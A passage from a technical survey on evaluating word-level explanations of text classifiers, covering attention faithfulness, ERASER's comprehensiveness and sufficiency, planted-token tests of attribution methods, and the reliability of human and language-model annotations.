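In soft attention, the whole prediction passes through the weighted average of the token vectors, so a token with a weight of 0 contributes nothing from its own vector. This guarantees faithfulness for vectors but not for words, because a word with a weight of 0 can still affect the prediction through other tokens' vectors, which carry information from the rest of the sentence.

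In the extreme case, every token has the same vector *h*. The weighted average is then *h* whatever the weights are, so the weights don't show which words matter. The original soft attention on RoBERTa, with its nearly uniform scores for the Th17 sentence, may have been close to this. The repaired model's high scores for "may" and "seems" are stronger evidence. The model could in theory move information from elsewhere in the sentence to exactly those two positions, but it's more likely that the two words themselves matter.

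The experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter used softmax attention without the minimum and maximum losses, so their results may not apply exactly to soft attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test would be easy to repeat with soft attention weights. If those weights helped a network that sees no context, that would be better evidence about the words than a high MAP alone.

### Removing the evidence

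If a classifier relied on certain words, removing them should change its prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures for a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the selected words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(selected words alone).

Here *p* is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the selected words. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because a low score means the selected words were enough for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Forest". Deleting the right words should lower the probability of "Forest", and keeping only those words should leave it about the same.

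Suppose that a hedge classifier gives "Cells may possibly divide" a 0.95 probability of being uncertain. With invented outputs for the shortened versions, the two measures are:

| Selected words | *p* without them | Comprehensiveness | *p* with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| may | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| may, possibly | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Cells | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

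"May" is enough for the prediction, but removing it changes little because "possibly" remains. Only the second selection does well on both measures. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

On movie reviews, the best method depended on the measure:

| Method | Agreement with annotators (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
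|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's scores matched the human annotations barely better than random scores did, yet removing its top words had the largest effect on the model's prediction. The two kinds of measure don't always conflict. On pairs of sentences for natural language inference, LIME scored higher than attention on both agreement (0.513 against 0.395) and comprehensiveness (0.437 against 0.105).

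Brinner and Zarrieß found a similar split in 2023. Their mask-optimisation method, MaRC, agreed best with annotators and had a comprehensiveness of 0.518. Shapley value sampling, which adds the words of a text one at a time in random order and credits each with the change in the output, had a lower MAP (0.439) but a higher comprehensiveness (0.728). They point out that this high score is unsurprising because the procedure closely resembles the comprehensiveness test. MaRC has a similar advantage, since it searches for words that are sufficient and comprehensive.

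#### The problem with deleting words

Deleting words produces text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so a drop in probability may come from the odd input rather than the loss of evidence. Deletion is especially a problem for grammar because the remaining text can still be ungrammatical. In the learner's sentence "I show last nigt", the annotators marked "show" and "nigt". Deleting both leaves "I last", which probably still looks like an error. A good classifier would still label it incorrect, so comprehensiveness would be near 0 even though the method had found both errors.

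Replacing words with a neutral mask token instead of deleting them doesn't necessarily help. In 2025, Kamp and colleagues computed sufficiency both ways and got similar scores. Text that is mostly mask tokens isn't natural either.

Kamp and colleagues also studied what sufficiency measures when people, rather than a method, choose the words. They fine-tuned four transformers on six datasets and compared each model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the human-marked words alone. Separately, they trained models on the word labels to measure how easily they could learn to find the marked words. Whether the marked words were enough for a prediction appeared to be unrelated to how easily models learned to find them, although Kamp and colleagues had expected sufficient words to be easy to find.

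Their explanation is that sufficiency largely reflects the effect of the other words. In a film review snippet, one model was more confident in a positive prediction when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full sentence, because the other words counted against that prediction. BERT's average sufficiency was positive across the tasks, meaning it lost confidence without the context, while ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, was more confident without it overall. The same human marks can therefore look adequate for one classifier and inadequate for another.

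This matters for zero-shot labelling because sufficiency can be measured without word labels when a method selects the words, so it is an appealing way to choose between labellers. Kamp and colleagues trained their word labellers on human annotations, so their result doesn't show whether this would work, but it gives little reason to think it would.

### Planting the evidence

Another approach is to decide in advance which words the classifier has to use. Bastings and colleagues added artificial examples, equal to 20% of the original data, to two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, they inserted one of two new tokens, "#0" or "#1", at a random place in a text and set the label to match. In a harder version, these tokens determined the label only if a third special token was also present. In another, the label depended on which of the two came first.

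They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test texts whose labels followed it, every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The classifiers therefore needed the planted tokens to predict the labels, so a faithful method should rank those tokens first. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top token in each text for the simple rule and the top two for the others. The ranges cover the three datasets.

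| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

(Integrated gradients used mask tokens as the blank input for BERT and zeros for the LSTM.)

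No method was reliable for both classifiers. Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it usually found only one of two planted tokens. When only one token was planted, gradient times input always found it for the LSTM, but less than 60% of the time for BERT. A method may therefore work on one network and fail on another, or find a single planted token but miss one when there are two.

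These results also differ from those on real reviews. In Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison, which used BERT, the better version of plain gradients had a MAP of 0.392 and a comprehensiveness of 0.287, well below LIME's 0.496. The difference may be because a planted token decides the label alone, while the evidence in a real review is spread over many words. Bastings and colleagues used a single training run for each result and didn't test attention.

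Planted evidence shows that agreement with annotators can be badly misleading. A method that correctly ranks the planted tokens "#0" and "#1" first would lose precision and AP against the original annotations, because no annotator marked those tokens. Researchers could test soft attention the same way, without annotating any words. They would plant tokens in sentences, train on the sentence labels alone, and check whether the planted tokens score above 0.5.

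### How reliable the annotations are

F1 and MAP treat the annotators' marks as correct, but the marks depend on the instructions and on who follows them.

#### Two rounds on the same reviews

The original annotators of the movie reviews marked 7.2% of the words. DeYoung and colleagues suspected these marks missed some of the evidence, so they collected more complete annotations for part of the data. In this second round, annotators marked 31.4% of the words.

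We can easily estimate the effect on the metrics if we assume that the second round includes everything from the first. In the table, we score each set of marks against the other as if it came from a labeller. For AP, we order the words inside the marks randomly, and do the same for the words outside them.

| Labels | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | second round | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
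| Every word | second round | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Second round | first round | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Every word | first round | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A labeller that copied the first annotators perfectly would have a lower F1 on the second set of marks than one that marked every word. Its AP would suffer less, because all its top-ranked words would be correct. A labeller that found all the evidence would look imprecise on both metrics if it were scored against the first set of marks, which is sparser. Bujel and colleagues tested their 2023 document models on similarly sparse marks, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been unmarked evidence.

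Annotators still disagree when their marks are more complete. DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority on 96 reviews with two annotators each, and report an average F1 of 0.80. With two annotators, a majority presumably means that both marked the word. Recall is then close to 1 by design (they report 0.99), so the precision of 0.69 better measures how much the two agreed. A direct F1 between them would also be about 0.69, still well above MaRC's 0.473.

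#### Disagreement about hate speech

People disagree even more about which words make a post hateful. Muscato and colleagues report agreement of 0.49 for the English dataset HateXplain and 0.62 for a Portuguese one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers have to combine the annotators' marks into one reference, and how they do so changes the scores.

In a hypothetical ten-word post, the first annotator marks only word A, the second marks A and B, and the third marks A, B, C and D. A method marks A and B, and ranks A, B, E, C and D highest, in that order.

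| Reference | Positive words | F1 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three | A | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Marked by at least two | A, B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marked by anyone | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.89 |

F1 changes more than AP here because the number of positive words changes while the number of marked words stays at two.

Muscato and colleagues argue that models should learn from the share of annotators who marked each word, which preserves their disagreement. On HateXplain, training one of their models on these shares instead of majority marks raised token F1 from 0.651 to 0.681 and AUPRC from 0.753 to 0.798. On the Portuguese data, it lowered token F1 from 0.745 to 0.655 and AUPRC from 0.831 to 0.814. That dataset has only two annotators, who agreed more, so there was less disagreement to learn from. The comparison also changes the loss function and uses only one random seed, so the evidence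 for training on shares is weak.

#### Differences between targeted groups

Agreement can be good on average but poor on some kinds of post. Talukdar and colleagues divided HateXplain by the group that each post targets, such as women, refugees or Jewish people, and measured the largest difference in average AUPRC between any two groups. RoBERTa classified posts better than BERT, but sizeable gaps remained. The gaps shrank substantially in a version of RoBERTa that also learned from the annotators' marks and was penalised for encoding which group a post targeted.

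Such a gap can come from the annotations rather than the classifier. Random scores have an AUPRC close to the share of marked words, so if annotators mark 15% of the words in posts about one group and 25% in posts about another, random scores would show a gap of about 0.10. Annotators may also agree with each other less on posts about some groups.

Chance widens the gap too, because the measure uses the two most extreme of eight groups. If AUPRC has a standard deviation of 0.3 between posts and each group has 100 posts, the expected gap is about 0.09 even when the groups don't differ. Talukdar and colleagues warn that small groups make their measure less certain. An overall F1 or MAP is also least informative about small groups. If posts about one group make up 5% of the data and have a MAP of 0.4 while all others have 0.6, the overall MAP is 0.59.

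#### Marks written by a language model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked words in film review sentences for Mihaila. Its marks had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77 against the human annotations, so it marked about a third more words than people did.

Given these figures, a labeller that agreed perfectly with people would have a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of only 0.66 if such marks were used as the reference without correction. Its MAP would fall too, because almost a quarter of the words it ranked highest would count as wrong. A labeller that tended to mark extra words, as the language model does, would score higher than the perfect one.

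Having people check the marks, as Mihaila apparently did for part of the test data, should remove some of these errors, but it makes agreement between annotators harder to interpret. Mihaila reports agreement of 0.84 for the film review sentences and 0.64 for the grammar data, compared with 0.46 for HateXplain, where people marked the words themselves. The tasks differ in difficulty, but two people who check the same suggested marks will also agree whenever both leave a mark unchanged. Having people mark some of the same sentences without seeing the suggestions could separate the two effects.
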